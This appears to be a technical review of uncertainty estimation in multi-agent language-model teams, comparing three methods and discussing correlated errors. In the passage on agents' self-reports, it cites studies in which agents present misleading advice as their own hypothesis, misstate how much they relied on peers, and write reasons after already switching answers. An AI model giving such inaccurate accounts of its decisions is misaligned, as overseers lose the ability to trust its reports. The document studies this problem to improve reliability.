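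One of the paper's own cases shows a problem with this formula. Three agents debated how many bond transactions would maximise the interest earned. One answered 20, with a log-probability of −59.67, then switched to the correct answer, 10, at −182.83 after reading the answers of two less confident agents. The formula gave the new answer a weight of $w = 0.11$, which produced a running confidence of −73.69. Li, Duan and colleagues present this as protection against unreliable peers, but most of the agent's running confidence in "10" came from its earlier confidence in "20".

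The method still works well on average. Across five question sets and two forms of teamwork, it reached an AUROC of 0.749 with Llama 4 Scout and 0.740 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.630 and 0.649 for the best score based only on the team's final output. As with PropUQ-MAS, most of the gain came from the simplest part, averaging the unadjusted log-probabilities over the run, which added about 0.07. Weighting by peers added another 0.03 to 0.05.

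Long responses have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, so UMAS partly measures wordiness. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, UMAS's lead over the best baseline shrank from about 12 points to 8.

They also tested whether an error that the team later corrects should still count against it. Scoring only the last round, which ignores corrected errors, lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.745 to 0.727. A team that corrected itself is apparently a little more likely to be wrong than one that was right from the start.

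### Data, gains and cost

| | PropUQ-MAS | IE-Prop | UMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Each output, during the run | Each output, after the run | The whole run |
| Needs marked answers for training | No | Yes | No |
| Models | Qwen3 (4B to 14B), Gemma 3 (12B) | Qwen3 (0.6B to 4B) | Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3.5 (9B) |
| Questions | Maths, medicine, programming | Maths, medicine, web pages | General knowledge, maths, medicine, programming |
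| Gain in AUROC | 0.06 over the last agent's own uncertainty | 0.05 over a trained reader of the last agent's text | 0.07 to 0.12 over the best score for the final output |
| Extra time per question | About 0.2 seconds | Running a text encoder and a small network | Under a millisecond |

The gains are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. IE-Prop was compared with the strongest baseline, a network that was also trained on marked answers and had access to everything except the incoming messages.

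All three take much less computation than running the whole team several times and checking whether the answers agree. In a test by Liu and colleagues on medical questions, the noisy-OR rule took 1.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.842, while a method that reruns the team took 41 seconds and reached 0.718. But UMAS and the faster version of PropUQ-MAS need the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. A system without them has to ask its agents how sure they are.

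Most of these tests measured only whether an estimate predicts errors. Li, Duan and colleagues also used UMAS to pick the least uncertain of five complete runs. On algebra problems, this raised the accuracy of debating GPT-4o mini agents from 83.7% to 96.3%, but it required five debates per question. They compared this method with picking by other uncertainty scores, so their results don't show how much a simple vote among the five answers would have achieved.

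### Asking agents what they relied on

In PropUQ-MAS, the agents supply the acceptance values themselves. After writing, each agent rates how much it reused each incoming message, from 0 to 1. But the formula needs a slightly different quantity, the chance of accepting a message *if it is wrong*. An agent that carefully checks ten messages and adopts the nine correct ones reuses most of what it receives but is unlikely to pass on an error.

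The reports do correlate with repeated errors. Liu and colleagues found that when a parent was wrong, the reader gave the same wrong answer 5% of the time if it reported the lowest reuse and 97.3% of the time if it reported the highest. However, an agent that makes the same mistake independently may also report high reuse because it sees that its answer matches the message.

In other settings, agents' accounts of their own decisions are less reliable. In *XYEval* (2026), agents that received misleading advice from a user often presented it as their own hypothesis. An agent that did this with a colleague's claim might report that it hadn't relied on the colleague. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made risky choices, and the responsibility they claimed had little relation to how far they had compromised.

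Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that an agent may settle on a new answer before it writes any reasons. They made debating agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one, compared with 22.3% of agents that reconsidered without seeing any peers. If an agent had already switched, the reasons it wrote afterwards can't have produced the change, so a system shouldn't rely on such reasons to work out where an answer came from.

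In the earlier example, an agent that reported an acceptance of 0.3 for the riskier message, when the true value was 0.9, would lower its estimated risk from 48% to 29%. A designer who distrusts these reports can set every acceptance to 1. In the test by Liu and colleagues, doing so lowered AUROC by only about 0.01, but it also means that rejecting a bad message no longer lowers an agent's estimated risk.

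### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents running on the same model tend to share its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or have the same architecture. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what this does to agreement. If two models wrongly accept a false claim at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it at the rate

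$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. That rises to 2.9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 5% if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors.

Shared errors distort the noisy-OR rule in the opposite direction. The rule assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the risk of reading both models when their errors overlap. With the same two error rates, the chance that at least one model is wrong is 14.5% if the errors are independent but only 10% if they overlap completely. The rule also overstates the risk when parents have a common source. Suppose a researcher's figure has a 30% chance of being wrong, two analysts copy it, and a writer relies on both analysts. If nobody makes a further mistake, the writer's true risk is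 30%, but the rule gives $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 51\%$. In a debate, one early error can reach the last agent by many such paths.

The rule also doesn't account for agreement between agents. Suppose two agents each have a 20% risk of error, choose between two equally likely answers, and pick the same one. The chance that the shared answer is wrong is about 6% if their errors are independent and 20% if they always err together. The rule gives a reader that accepts both an inherited risk of 36%. It is better suited to a report assembled from several parts, where one bad part spoils the whole, than to several answers to one question.

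IE-Prop may learn some of these overlaps from its training runs. Ganguly and colleagues show that their formula's approximation can become less accurate when uncertain senders tend to be wrong together. A network trained on one team also may not suit a team whose agents behave differently.

A confident misconception that all the agents share is more dangerous, because each agent's local uncertainty is low and there is little estimated risk to pass on. Li, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UMAS can't detect this case, since no peer disagrees. Debate can make it more common. Batra and colleagues found that copies of one model were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

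Mixing models from different developers helps less than one would expect. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read models' judgements from their internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the same states were read with another method. Each model's own error rate mattered about as much as the correlation, so replacing one model with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit.

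Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one pass this check, and an observer who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Detecting their error requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as the original file or a test that someone has run.
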